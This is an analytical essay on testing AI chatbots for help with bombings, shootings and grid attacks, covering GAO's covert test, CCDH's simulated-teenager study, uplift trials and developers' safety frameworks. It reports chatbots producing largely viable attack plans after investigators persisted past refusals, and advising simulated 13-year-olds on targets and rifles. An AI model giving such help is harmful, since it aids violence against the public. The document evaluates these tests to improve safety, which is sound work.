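Evaluators should also keep the general questions about terrorism. The biothreat team set aside questions about secret communications and venue security because they apply to any kind of attack. That was reasonable for a test of biological risk, but attackers with guns and bombs have asked chatbots about these topics. An attacker who buys a gun from a shop may have little else to ask about.

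Even a good task list doesn't distinguish attackers from harmless users. Ackerman and colleagues warn that the prompts most useful to an unskilled attacker may be identical to those of a harmless beginner. Harmless beginners are much more common with guns and explosives, so each benchmark question needs a realistic lawful counterpart.

### Remembering a case and solving a new problem

Contamination occurs when test questions, or material very close to them, appear in a model's training data, so the model can do well by recalling the answers. The risk is greater for tests based on famous attacks, which generate years of news reports, court judgments and books. A model trained on accounts of why a well-known bomb failed may repeat the explanation perfectly, yet be unable to work out why an unfamiliar device doesn't work. An attacker with a broken device needs that diagnosis, and an account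 of a different device's failure may not help him.

Evaluators can estimate how much of a model's score comes from memory by changing the details of well-known failures. Suppose a model correctly explains 90% of the well-known failures but only 45% of equally difficult invented ones. If it remembered some of the well-known answers and had a 45% chance of working out each of the others, it remembered about 82% of the well-known answers, since 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.45 is roughly 0.90. Evaluators could run this check on industrial accidents and broken machinery without writing anything about weapons.

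Dropping famous examples altogether would create a different error. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) object to benchmarks that replace notorious biological agents with safer stand-ins. There may be less public laboratory information about the notorious agent but much more about its history as a weapon, so a model's knowledge of the stand-in is a poor guide to its knowledge of the agent itself. The same probably applies to notorious types of bomb. A test should include both well-known and unfamiliar examples and report their scores separately.

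Contamination can also make a model look safer than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* found that safety filters did substantially worse on new harmful prompts than on published ones, which suggests that some filters had learned the published prompts. Scale AI keeps about half of its requests private for this reason.

DeepSeek-R1 had a risk score of 78 on FORTRESS's public requests and 74 on the leaderboard, which also uses the private ones. If all 1,010 requests count equally, it scored about 71 on the private set. The model came out before FORTRESS did, so training on the public requests can't explain the difference, and the private ones are probably a little easier to refuse. A newer model that did well on the public requests and worse on the private ones might have been trained on the public set.

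Developers can also overreact to a publicised attack. If they train a model to refuse any mention of it, historians and journalists may be unable to ask the model what happened. Testing the model with harmless questions about the attack would reveal this.

*ABC-Bench* recommends basing threat models on historical attempts as well as on what new technology may make possible. That is good advice for explosives and firearms too, because regulations, expert judgement and real incidents miss different things.

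| Starting point | Example | What it covers well | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | SOSBench | Officially recognised hazards, including some that no attacker has used | Practical skills, ordinary products and questions about guns, whose legality depends on where the user lives |
| Expert threat model | FORTRESS, the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark | The stages of an attack that specialists can foresee | Methods that specialists don't imagine and mistakes that only beginners make |
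| Incident | A replay of the Las Vegas soldier's questions | The wording, order and stated reasons of a real attacker's questions | Attackers nobody caught, methods nobody has tried, and models that have memorised the case |

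## The US Government Accountability Office's covert test

Benchmarks mostly score answers one at a time, so they may not show whether a model's answers would add up to a workable plan. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to find out by posing as ordinary customers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, gathering enough answers from each for an attack plan, and asking specialists to judge the results. GAO published its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), on 18 November. The report is good evidence that skilled and persistent people could get dangerous help from all four chatbots that spring, but it doesn't establish how useful that help was.

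### Two scenarios and four platforms

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested the investigation. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), she asked GAO to describe how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that would worsen national security threats and economic harms. GAO's two scenarios, a mass-casualty attack with a homemade bomb and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage, closely match that request.

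Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) says that GAO chose the scenarios with its internal experts, and doesn't trace either to a particular attack. The experts may have had recent bombings in mind, but a plan to kill many people with a bomb could have been based on Oklahoma City, Palm Springs or no real case. Real incidents may have strengthened the case for testing, but there is no sign that they shaped the scenarios. In this respect the test is more like FORTRESS, which specialists also wrote, than a replay of a real attacker's questions.

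MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO used surveys and web traffic data to choose widely used American platforms. This is a sensible way to find the chatbots that most people, and so probably most attackers, would try first, but it leaves out open-weight models.

The investigators then assigned two platforms to each scenario at random.

| | Mass-casualty scenario | Economic-harm scenario |
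|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Two | Two |
| Weapon type suggested | A vehicle bomb, by both | A drone by one, firearms by the other |
| Safeguards | Both platforms refused at first | Both platforms' safeguards responded |
| Expert opinion | The bombs would detonate | The attacks would affect the grid |

FedScoop reports that both grid plans used drones, but GAO lists firearms for one of them. The difference matters for evaluating firearms knowledge because that was the only one of the four tests in which guns were the method, and the platform suggested using them, which takes much less technical knowledge than making them.

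Random assignment stopped the investigators from giving the bomb scenario to the chatbots they expected to do worst, but with only two platforms in each group, it couldn't ensure the groups were alike. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of technology and cybersecurity, told Cybernews that the grid plans had some errors and the bomb plans had none. If two of the platforms were more accurate than the other two on any subject, there was a one in six chance that both would get the bomb scenario, because there are six ways to choose two platforms out of four. The difference Walsh described is therefore weak evidence that chatbots know more about bombs than about attacking the grid.

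For the same reason, nobody can rank the platforms. Each one faced a single scenario, so a worse result could come from the platform, the subject or luck. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic about this, and that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance.

Four successes in four attempts are still informative. If the investigators' chance of success on a platform of this kind had been below 47%, they would have succeeded all four times less than 5% of the time. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, which is generous, because the same team probably carried lessons from one platform to the next. But GAO wanted to know whether someone could do this at all, not how often, and one success is enough to show that. Its older covert tests worked the same way. *Investigative Operations*, from 2007, describes investigators with counterfeit documents who crossed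 the northern and southern borders with radioactive material.

### What 12 hours means

Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce a plan, which is the most quoted number in the report. GAO adds that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Hassan was less careful, saying that a terrorist could log on and in less than 12 hours "walk away with a concrete playbook".

According to MeriTalk, the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses and drew on outside sources and their own experience, so the plans were not the platforms' work alone. Professional investigators know which questions to ask and can tell when an answer is incomplete. A beginner might take much longer or stop after the first few refusals.

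The 12 hours don't appear to include checking the answers, either. GAO checked them through research, surveillance, site visits and interviews with experts. IBTimes UK reports that GAO found the answers included inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and proposed a date that didn't match any scheduled event. An attacker who wanted a reliable plan would have to do some of the same checking, which takes time and is one of the stages at which other people may notice him.

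### What "largely viable" supports

GAO concluded that the plans were "largely viable". This is a stronger finding than most tests of disposition can produce, because the investigators checked whether the information was correct as well as whether the chatbot supplied it. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* quotes Walsh as saying that a bomb squad commander looked at the recipe and confirmed that it would detonate.

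Walsh's statement that the two bomb plans were "free of hallucinations", or invented facts, is probably too strong. FedScoop reports that only two of the four plans gave exact dates and times, and Homeland Security Newswire says these were the bomb plans, so the wrong date was probably in one of them. Walsh may have been talking only about the devices.

The commander's opinion is also limited because he was judging a recipe on paper, and someone who has handled explosives for years may unknowingly fill in a missing step that a beginner couldn't. GAO rightly changed some of its checks for safety and didn't test every instruction, so nobody knows how often a beginner following the recipe would succeed. "Would detonate" is also a low standard. Most of the subway bombings discussed earlier had some effect, but only about a fifth are known to have killed anyone.

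A future test could check the specialists as well as the chatbots. GAO could mix the chatbots' instructions with others that contain known mistakes, then have several technicians review them separately without knowing which are which. The technicians' approval would be much better evidence if they caught nine in ten of the known mistakes than if they caught only half, since a chatbot's recipe could then contain a serious mistake and still pass.

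It is also unclear whose plans the specialists judged. Suppose a plan has 20 parts that all need to be right, and the chatbot supplied 16 and the investigators four. If the four were trivial, the chatbot did nearly all of the work. If one of the four parts corrected a chatbot's mistake, the chatbot's version would have failed even though the finished plan was viable.

The description "largely viable" supports the claim that experienced investigators could use these chatbots to make plans that specialists found mostly sound. GAO went further, writing that malicious actors who carried out the plans "could have caused grave harm". This may well be true, but causing that harm would also take materials, practice and luck, which the test didn't examine. GAO is more careful elsewhere, accepting that the success of a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond the information the platforms supplied.

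### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content out of an AI system. It mainly objected that GAO had no search baseline, and GAO replied that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of the investigation.

The only problem with that reply is that GAO made a claim about speed. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes the report as saying that plans which "could have taken weeks or months" took hours with AI. This is a claim of large uplift, and GAO can't reasonably put it in the report while treating the measurement behind it as somebody else's job.

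The comparison also sets 12 hours of testing against "weeks or months," which sounds like calendar time. Three weeks of evenings, at two hours each, come to 42 hours of work. If a search engine user needed 42 hours for the same plan, the chatbot saved at least 30 hours, and the search engine took 3.5 times as long. If the same investigators could have done it in 15 hours with a search engine, the chatbot saved them perhaps three hours. The Oslo attacker's 200 hours of study would imply a much bigger saving, but they aren't comparable because he was learning to build a bomb and GAO's investigators didn't build anything.

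GAO conceded that the details were "not novel" and that many were on the internet, but as with the Las Vegas bomber's questions, that doesn't rule out uplift. GAO also claimed that the chatbots could suggest ideas or methods that basic research would not readily turn up. This is more interesting than the claim about speed, since a new idea could help even an attacker with months to prepare. GAO could check it fairly easily by giving a second team the same scenarios and only a search engine, then asking specialists which of the chatbots' ideas that team had missed.

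Until someone does this, my best reading of the evidence would be misleadingly precise if it were a number.

### OpenAI's replay

OpenAI instead complained that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT supplied from what came from the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO pointed to further information in its methodology and said that ChatGPT ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

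OpenAI then ran the requests behind 325 of the responses through its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported that the new model refused more often and offered safer alternatives. According to FedScoop, OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and Astra refused the requests behind them. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified these results.

Three out of 325 is less than 1%. In his interview, Walsh described discussing more than 300 prompts with one company, probably OpenAI. Its representatives said that about a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the investigator towards something less harmful. Walsh responded that the investigators got what they were after anyway.

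ChatGPT behaved acceptably more than 99% of the time by OpenAI's count, but it still failed the test because an attacker can ignore 322 unhelpful answers and use the other three. Three may also be an undercount of the answers that could help an attacker. Telling someone when a building is open breaks no policy, but the answer can still become part of a plan. Scoring each response separately misses this, as it did with the invented conversation about the man and his old workplace.

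The replay is useful evidence that OpenAI fixed the particular weaknesses GAO found. It is much weaker evidence of how Astra would do against the same investigators, because they changed their approach when ChatGPT refused, while the replay used a fixed list of old requests. Suppose only one in 325 of Astra's responses fell short, a third of the older model's rate. If each response carried the same independent risk, someone who sent 325 requests would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one bad answer, down from 95% with the older model. A better test would give GAO's investigators another 12 hours with Astra.

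The other companies also said their products had improved since the spring, and GAO accepts that it tested them at one point in time. Homeland Security Newswire lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Given any such improvements, the results may exaggerate how easily someone could get the same answers in November. But newer models tend to contain more knowledge as well as refuse more requests, so a failure by one could be more serious.

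SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, added that the investigators had used paid American accounts, which it considers less risky than free or foreign ones. If it monitors those accounts less closely, GAO may have had an easier time than a free user would. But this is a weak defence, since an attacker in the United States can also buy a subscription.

IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after testing ended and that two others removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO couldn't tell whether those removals were safety measures or errors. According to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the removals happened on the two platforms in the grid scenario. If so, the suspension came from one of the two companies whose chatbots had helped plan a bombing, and the other has no reported reaction. Anthropic told GAO that it designs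 its safeguards on the assumption that any single one can fail. That assumption is right, but it makes safeguards that act after a chatbot has answered important, and deleting an answer the user has already read offers little protection.

### Simulated teenagers and ten chatbots

GAO's investigators were about as capable as testers get. In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published tests that simulated a very different user. GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses, with advice on topics such as targets and weapons.

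Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* says that the researchers signalled an interest in violence and designed the tests to reflect a range of real American and European attacks, including school shootings and knife attacks. Real incidents therefore influenced this test more clearly than GAO's, at least in the types of attack, though not necessarily in the wording of the questions. The GMA News report takes its title from DeepSeek's sign-off in a conversation about choosing a rifle.

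The two tests are hard to compare. CCDH's headline figure counts responses that assisted the user, while GAO tested whether a long effort on each platform produced a plan. Telling a boy where to find a school would count against a chatbot in CCDH's test, and rightly so if he had been talking about violence, but in GAO's test it would be only a small part of a plan. OpenAI used a third standard, its own policies, to count three bad responses in 325. Most of the gap between that figure and CCDH's "over half" could come from the scoring rather than from ChatGPT becoming much safer within a few months.

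"More than half" also doesn't show how often each chatbot assisted. A chatbot that assisted 51% of the time counts the same as one that assisted every time, and one that assisted 49% of the time would be among the two that look better.

Still, I think the teenage user is the more realistic of the two for most shootings.

The Tumbler Ridge shooter was 18, and police in Montreal and Israel have accused even younger people of planning attacks with a chatbot's help. Few of them probably had an investigator's patience or training. GAO's test better represents the trained specialists described by former Boko Haram members, who kept trying after a refusal. A developer should want to pass tests based on both kinds of user, since safeguards that stop an impulsive teenager may do little against a professional. A chatbot may also resist a professional for ten hours and still have a friendly conversation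 about rifles with a teenager.

CCDH's method would also benefit from comparison conversations, like the one suggested for Tumbler Ridge, in which testers posing as teenagers ask about the same places and weapons without mentioning violence.

### What evaluators should publish

GAO did not disclose its prompts or which platform produced which results. Walsh told Cybernews that there was "rigorous internal debate" about releasing the work, and that staying silent would have been like "putting your head in the sand". He was right to release it, because Congress can't weigh a risk that its own auditors keep secret. The main finding also gives very little help to attackers, who could learn by trying that chatbots sometimes comply with harmful requests.

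GAO was also right to withhold the prompts. Publishing working prompts would let a beginner skip the part of the test that required the investigators' skill, and the prompts could keep working on other models, especially open-weight ones, after the four companies had fixed theirs.

The case for concealing the platforms is weaker. Concealment keeps attackers from learning which platform would help them most, but they could try all four in under 48 hours, since each takes less than 12. It also keeps customers and legislators from learning which company has the most to fix, and lets each company allow people to assume that the worst result was someone else's. The best argument for anonymity is that readers would have ranked the platforms, which four results from two scenarios can't support. If GAO repeats the test with every platform in every scenario, that argument would no longer apply. CCDH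 named the chatbots it tested, so readers could tell which companies were responsible for the results.

This secrecy prevents outsiders from reproducing the test. That would be a very serious flaw in an ordinary experiment, but it matters less here because companies replace their models so often that even a researcher with every prompt might be unable to rerun the test on the spring versions. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't read what the investigators typed or what ChatGPT wrote back, so they can't settle OpenAI's complaint about who supplied which details.

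The companies need the exchanges even more than outsiders do. OpenAI evidently had its requests, since it replayed them. Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings, and in October, months after the testing, it was still asking GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. *Investigative Operations* describes a better practice from GAO's own past, a "corrective action briefing" at which investigators told the tested organisation what they had found and, if necessary, suggested remedies. Withholding a prompt from the public protects people, but a company that can't see it will find the weakness harder to fix.

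Government testers already share findings this way elsewhere. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation got early access to an OpenAI product, looked for security flaws and helped the company fix them. The public received only an outline of the flaws. This arrangement is quicker than a covert audit, but it depends on the company's consent, and a company that knows it is being tested may behave differently. GAO's secrecy beforehand was valuable for that reason, but it was unnecessary once the testing was over.

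A chatbot's willingness to help is also harder to fix than a software flaw. An engineer can patch a flaw and check that the patch works, but a model that refuses one version of a request may answer another. Companies therefore need to see the whole exchange, including the failed attempts, and to share their findings with competitors whose models may have the same weakness. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, where Heath would house his proposed reporting channel, could also circulate these findings. GNET notes that nearly all the AI labs or their parent companies are members, and that the forum has a working group on AI.

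Evaluators can publish much of what an outsider needs to judge a test without helping an attacker, and they should do so routinely. This includes the exact model versions and types of account, the number of requests and refusals, the hours spent, the testers' experience, how many parts of each plan came from the chatbot, and how often the specialists disagreed. Evaluators can give the prompts and full exchanges to the companies immediately and to an independent reviewer, much as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for biological tests. The reviewer could then tell the public whether OpenAI's complaint was fair without publishing what ChatGPT wrote.

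## Controlled studies and developers' thresholds

GAO's investigators had no second team doing the same work without a chatbot, so their test couldn't measure uplift. In a controlled uplift study, researchers give similar people the same task but let only some of them use a model. Specialists then score the results without knowing who had access to it. Researchers usually assign people to groups at random, because people who choose to use a chatbot may be more skilled or determined than those who don't.

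The first studies of biological risk were small, and some had no comparison group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviews them and notes that a 2023 exercise with undergraduates didn't test whether chatbots added risk beyond ordinary internet access. The studies that compared the two all found an increase in risk that was not statistically significant.

### Two planning exercises and a laboratory trial

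Meta ran a study of this kind before it released Llama 3, a family of open-weight models, in 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams used the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3, with tools for searching the web, running code and consulting hundreds of preloaded scientific papers. Specialists scored four stages of each plan, then used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds to reduce individual bias.

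Meta found no significant uplift, overall or in any subgroup, and concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk. But it did not publish the number of teams or the range of effects consistent with its data. It said a preliminary study had shown that the sample was large enough, but this is hard to assess without knowing how large an effect Meta was trying to detect. Meta could not recall the models after release, so it could not have reversed any uplift that the study missed.

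Gupta and colleagues published a much larger planning study in July 2026. Most of their 527 participants had a little education in a relevant science but no expertise. One group planned an attack with a search engine, and a second used an unreleased model from the start. A third group planned with a search engine on the first day, then returned for four hours to revise their plans with the model. This design separately measures how much the model helps people write a plan and how much it helps them improve one.

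Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the model improved both new and revised plans on the same measure. Both improvements had to remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and each had to be at least a tenth of the scoring scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The developer then retrained the model and updated its filters, and the model scored below the thresholds in repeat tests.

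Such a demanding rule prevents false alarms but makes false reassurance more likely. If each comparison had a 70% chance of detecting a real improvement, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 49% of the time. The comparison for revised plans has another weakness. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from four more hours of work. The comparison for new plans avoids this problem.

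The specialists' estimates also look unreliable as probabilities. Technical specialists gave the chemical plans an average 11% chance of delivering the weapon and the same chance of causing at least 100 casualties, which implies that nearly every release would cause that many. In the historical database that Gupta and colleagues used, only 11 of 214 chemical attacks, about 5%, did so. Some past attackers were not trying to harm a hundred people, which explains part of the gap. Still, these estimates are safer for comparing plans than for predicting how often the plans would work.

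*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested physical laboratory work instead of written plans. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools for the 76 in the control group. The other 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety filters. Staff taught laboratory safety but not technique, and the assessors did not know who had used a model.

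Four people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without access (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

The other results mostly favoured the models. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group had got that far. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the model group succeeded against 55% of the control group, and did so about six days sooner. A pooled analysis put the ratio for a typical task at about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. But the result is roughly what one would expect if the models helped modestly.

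Participants in both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. This fits Kenney's view that written instructions are a poor way to teach practical skills, since a video can show someone's hands. The models also made mistakes. People who used the models for one of the harder tasks requested their materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

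### Why a non-significant result does not prove there was no effect

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group would finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures).

A trial like this will usually show no significant difference whether or not the models help. The chance of that result is 64% if the models double the odds and about 95% if they have no effect. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the eight-week laboratory trial, and then learned only that the result was not significant, should raise their estimate of the chance of no effect only from 50% to about 60%, which is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.64). The control group did slightly better on the core tasks, which justifies a little more confidence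 that the uplift was not huge.

A developer that wants to claim its model gives no material uplift should decide beforehand how much uplift would be too much, then check whether the study rules out that amount. The pooled result from Hong and colleagues would reassure a developer whose threshold is a ratio of 3, which lies outside the interval, but not one whose threshold is 1.5, which lies inside it. Nobody can make this check for Meta's study because Meta published no interval.

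The opposite mistake is to treat the top of an interval as the finding. The laboratory trial's results are compatible with a ratio of 2.6, but also with the model making beginners perform worse.

Even a precise result applies only to the models and users in the study. Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced, and they warn against reading the result as a worst case. Two-fifths of the participants who had access to models never uploaded a photo, although one could have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. But participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that practice with chatbots would have changed much.

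### Safe substitutes for bombs and guns

None of these three studies covers conventional explosives or firearms. Meta described the stages of its scenarios as those of a CBRNE attack, but every scenario was biological or chemical. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies, none of which covers bombs or guns. But they looked only for CBRN studies and missed Meta's, so their list doesn't rule out a public study of conventional weapons.

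Researchers can't ask beginners to build bombs, but they could give them harmless problems that require similar skills. For example, beginners could assemble an unfamiliar household device from three contradictory sets of instructions, or work out why a 3D-printed hinge keeps breaking. One group would use only a search engine, and the other would also use a language model. The study would measure whether the model helps people choose between conflicting sources and learn from failure, and it would record who gave up, which most case files don't.

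Researchers need to choose the task's difficulty carefully because it affects how many participants they need. If 5% of the control group succeed, a study needs about 510 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If half succeed, it needs about 130 in each group. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be harder than it was and the later tasks to be much easier than they were. A cheap pilot with a few dozen people would reveal most such mistakes.

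Specialists would have to test a model's knowledge of weapons separately from a substitute study, because the model may be able to explain far more about printed hinges than about explosives. The model might also refuse to discuss a weapon, and a user who fears injury or arrest may work differently from a volunteer working on a hinge. The study also would not cover getting controlled materials without attracting attention. Hong and colleagues' result has the same limitation, because they supplied the laboratory and the materials.

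Such a study could at most estimate how much a beginner with the materials might gain if a model has as much information about the weapon as about the substitute and does not refuse to help. Testing several different tasks would make the inference from substitute to weapon more reliable, because the models in the laboratory trial seemed to help with some tasks and not others.

### What to compare a new model with

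The size of any uplift depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Suppose 17% of beginners complete a harmless technical task with a new model.

| What the comparison group has | Success rate | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine with all AI features blocked | 10% | 7 points |
| An ordinary search engine, including its AI-written answers | 13% | 4 points |
| The best open-weight model already available | 16% | 1 point |

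All three figures could be correct. The first measures how much the technology as a whole has added. The second measures what a typical person would gain by switching to the new model, and the third measures what the new model's release would change for someone who already has the best alternative. Hong and colleagues used the first comparison, since they blocked even the AI summaries above search results.

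Reflection AI, an American developer, used the third for Beam, the open-weight model it described in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The rating means that Beam does not materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models".

This comparison is reasonable because keeping Beam private would protect hardly anyone if an attacker can already download an equally capable model. Beam scored highest of 13 open-weight models on a test of knowledge about human pathogens, but only one percentage point separated the top five. With other models so close, withholding Beam would have harmed its lawful users more than it hindered an attacker.

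The baseline rises with every release, which can hide accumulated uplift. If ten developers in turn each release a model that adds one point of uplift over the previous one, beginners end up ten points better off, but every developer could truthfully report a negligible effect. This could happen quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months. Developers could reveal the accumulation by also reporting uplift over a fixed baseline, such as a search engine with AI features blocked or the best open-weight model from a set date.

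Reflection AI also compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Twenty people without scientific training, ten with each model, had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

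Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference was not significant, yet concludes that neither model gives beginners material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because nobody worked without a model. It was also too small to rule out occasional successes. Even if one in four Beam users could produce a high-scoring plan, there would be a 6% chance that none of ten did. The company sensibly treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several, and says it is starting laboratory trials for more capable models.

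None of Beam's four risk areas covers explosives or firearms. Reflection AI does test whether Beam refuses requests about violence, a category that includes modifying civilian weapons. Beam refused or redirected 88.8% of the harmful requests in this category, more than any of the 12 other models, which ranged from about 36% to 85%. But the category also covers assault, torture and extremist recruitment, and has only 100 conversations, so the score is very little evidence of how Beam handles requests about guns. Beam's refusals are also weak protection because users can remove its safeguards.

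### What developers forbid, test and guard against

Developers of closed models have rules about weapons in both their usage policies, which set out what customers may not do, and their safety frameworks, which set thresholds at which the developer must strengthen its own safeguards. The usage policies cover conventional weapons, but the safety frameworks mostly do not.

| Developer | What the usage policy forbids | Whose access to weapons the framework is concerned with |
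|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (policy of October 2025) | Developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones and CBRNE | Novices who might make biological or chemical weapons |
| Anthropic (policy of September 2025) | Producing, modifying, designing or illegally acquiring weapons or explosives | People with undergraduate-level training who might make CBRN weapons |
| Google (policy of December 2024) | Facilitating terrorism or illegal activity, in more general terms | Actors with low to medium resources who might make CBRN weapons |

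The descriptions of the frameworks follow the versions that Gupta and colleagues compare, and developers revise these documents often.

Read literally, the rule in OpenAI's usage policy would stop a hunter from using ChatGPT to choose a rifle, whereas Anthropic's rule forbids only illegal acquisition. A tester who scores each model against its own developer's policy would therefore mark the same answer as a failure for one company and acceptable for the other. To compare models across companies, the tester needs a single standard.

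Developers' tests on conventional weapons mostly measure whether models refuse requests. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists CBRN weapons and the production, modification or distribution of weapons or explosives as separate subjects in its refusal test. Developers' tests on CBRN weapons are much more extensive. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes how Amazon used knowledge benchmarks and independent uplift studies to decide whether its model was safe with respect to the CBRN threshold.

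METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. According to the comparison, when a model approaches a threshold, its developer must protect the model's files better against theft and reduce the risk that users misuse it. The thresholds concern dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that operates or improves itself without people. A model could become much better at diagnosing faulty bombs without triggering either safeguard, though its developer would still want it to refuse such requests.

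The range of weapons covered by OpenAI's frameworks has changed over time. An early version of its framework tracked all four types of CBRN weapons. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons but no longer gives nuclear and radiological weapons the same status. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers all four types again. None of the three documents includes conventional explosives among its main risk categories.

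They would probably not meet OpenAI's own criteria for tracking a risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Help with a homemade bomb is plausible, and any resulting deaths are irreversible. But OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which a single homemade bomb would almost never cause. The definition leaves unclear whether many small attacks that used the same model should count together.

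Gupta and colleagues set a lower threshold of 100 casualties, but they count only CBRN weapons. Their scope would include a chemical attack that injured 100 people but not a car bomb that injured 150. This restriction is reasonable if the purpose is to study unfamiliar weapons, but it can't be justified by the number of victims alone.

The US government's testing agreements have a similar emphasis. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. When the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, it told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That list isn't exhaustive, so the centre could also test what models know about bombs and guns, but the instructions give it no particular reason to do so.

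### Thresholds taken from past attacks

In one of their criteria, Gupta and colleagues use real incidents to decide how reliable an attack plan must be before it causes concern. They set the threshold at the share of past plots in which attackers used the weapon, which was 7% for radiological plots (three of 42) and 55% for chemical plots (214 of 387). Specialists estimated that radiological plans written with the model had at least a 23% chance of delivering the weapon, well above the radiological threshold. They put the chance for chemical plans at about 11%, well below the chemical threshold.

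This method would work badly for common weapons because the threshold rises as attackers become more successful. About 77.5% of the subway bombings discussed earlier counted as successful. If evaluators used that figure as the threshold, a model could pass after helping beginners write bomb plans with a 60% chance of working, even if the same beginners would have reached only 20% with a search engine. For a weapon that almost nobody has used successfully, a model would fail if the plans had a 10% chance of working, even if it had contributed nothing to them. The criterion measures the quality of the plans rather than the model's effect on it. Gupta and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also requiring a comparison with the control groups before they declare that a model gives uplift. For explosives, incidents would be more useful for estimating how many people attempt each kind of attack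 and how many people each successful attack kills.

### Frequent small harms and rare large ones

Some invented figures show why those numbers matter. Suppose that attackers make 200 attempts a year with homemade bombs or guns, a model raises their chance of success by two percentage points, and each successful attack kills five people. The model then adds 200 × 0.02 × 5 = 20 expected deaths a year. If it also raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by 0.1 percentage points, that adds another 0.001 × 10,000 = 10.

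In this example, the common attacks cause twice as many expected deaths as the rare one, yet a framework limited to CBRN weapons would cover only the rare one. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, though. If only 40% of the bombers and gunmen use the model, expected deaths from the common attacks fall to eight, fewer than from the rare attack. If the rare attack could kill a million people, its expected deaths rise to 1,000.

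Experiments are unlikely to settle which assumptions are right. Detecting a rise in success from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 people in each group, more than 40 times the number in the whole laboratory trial. No experiment could measure a 0.1-point change in the chance of a catastrophe. Evaluators can at least check the number of ordinary attacks and their death tolls against decades of records, but the figures for the rare attack rest almost entirely on judgement.

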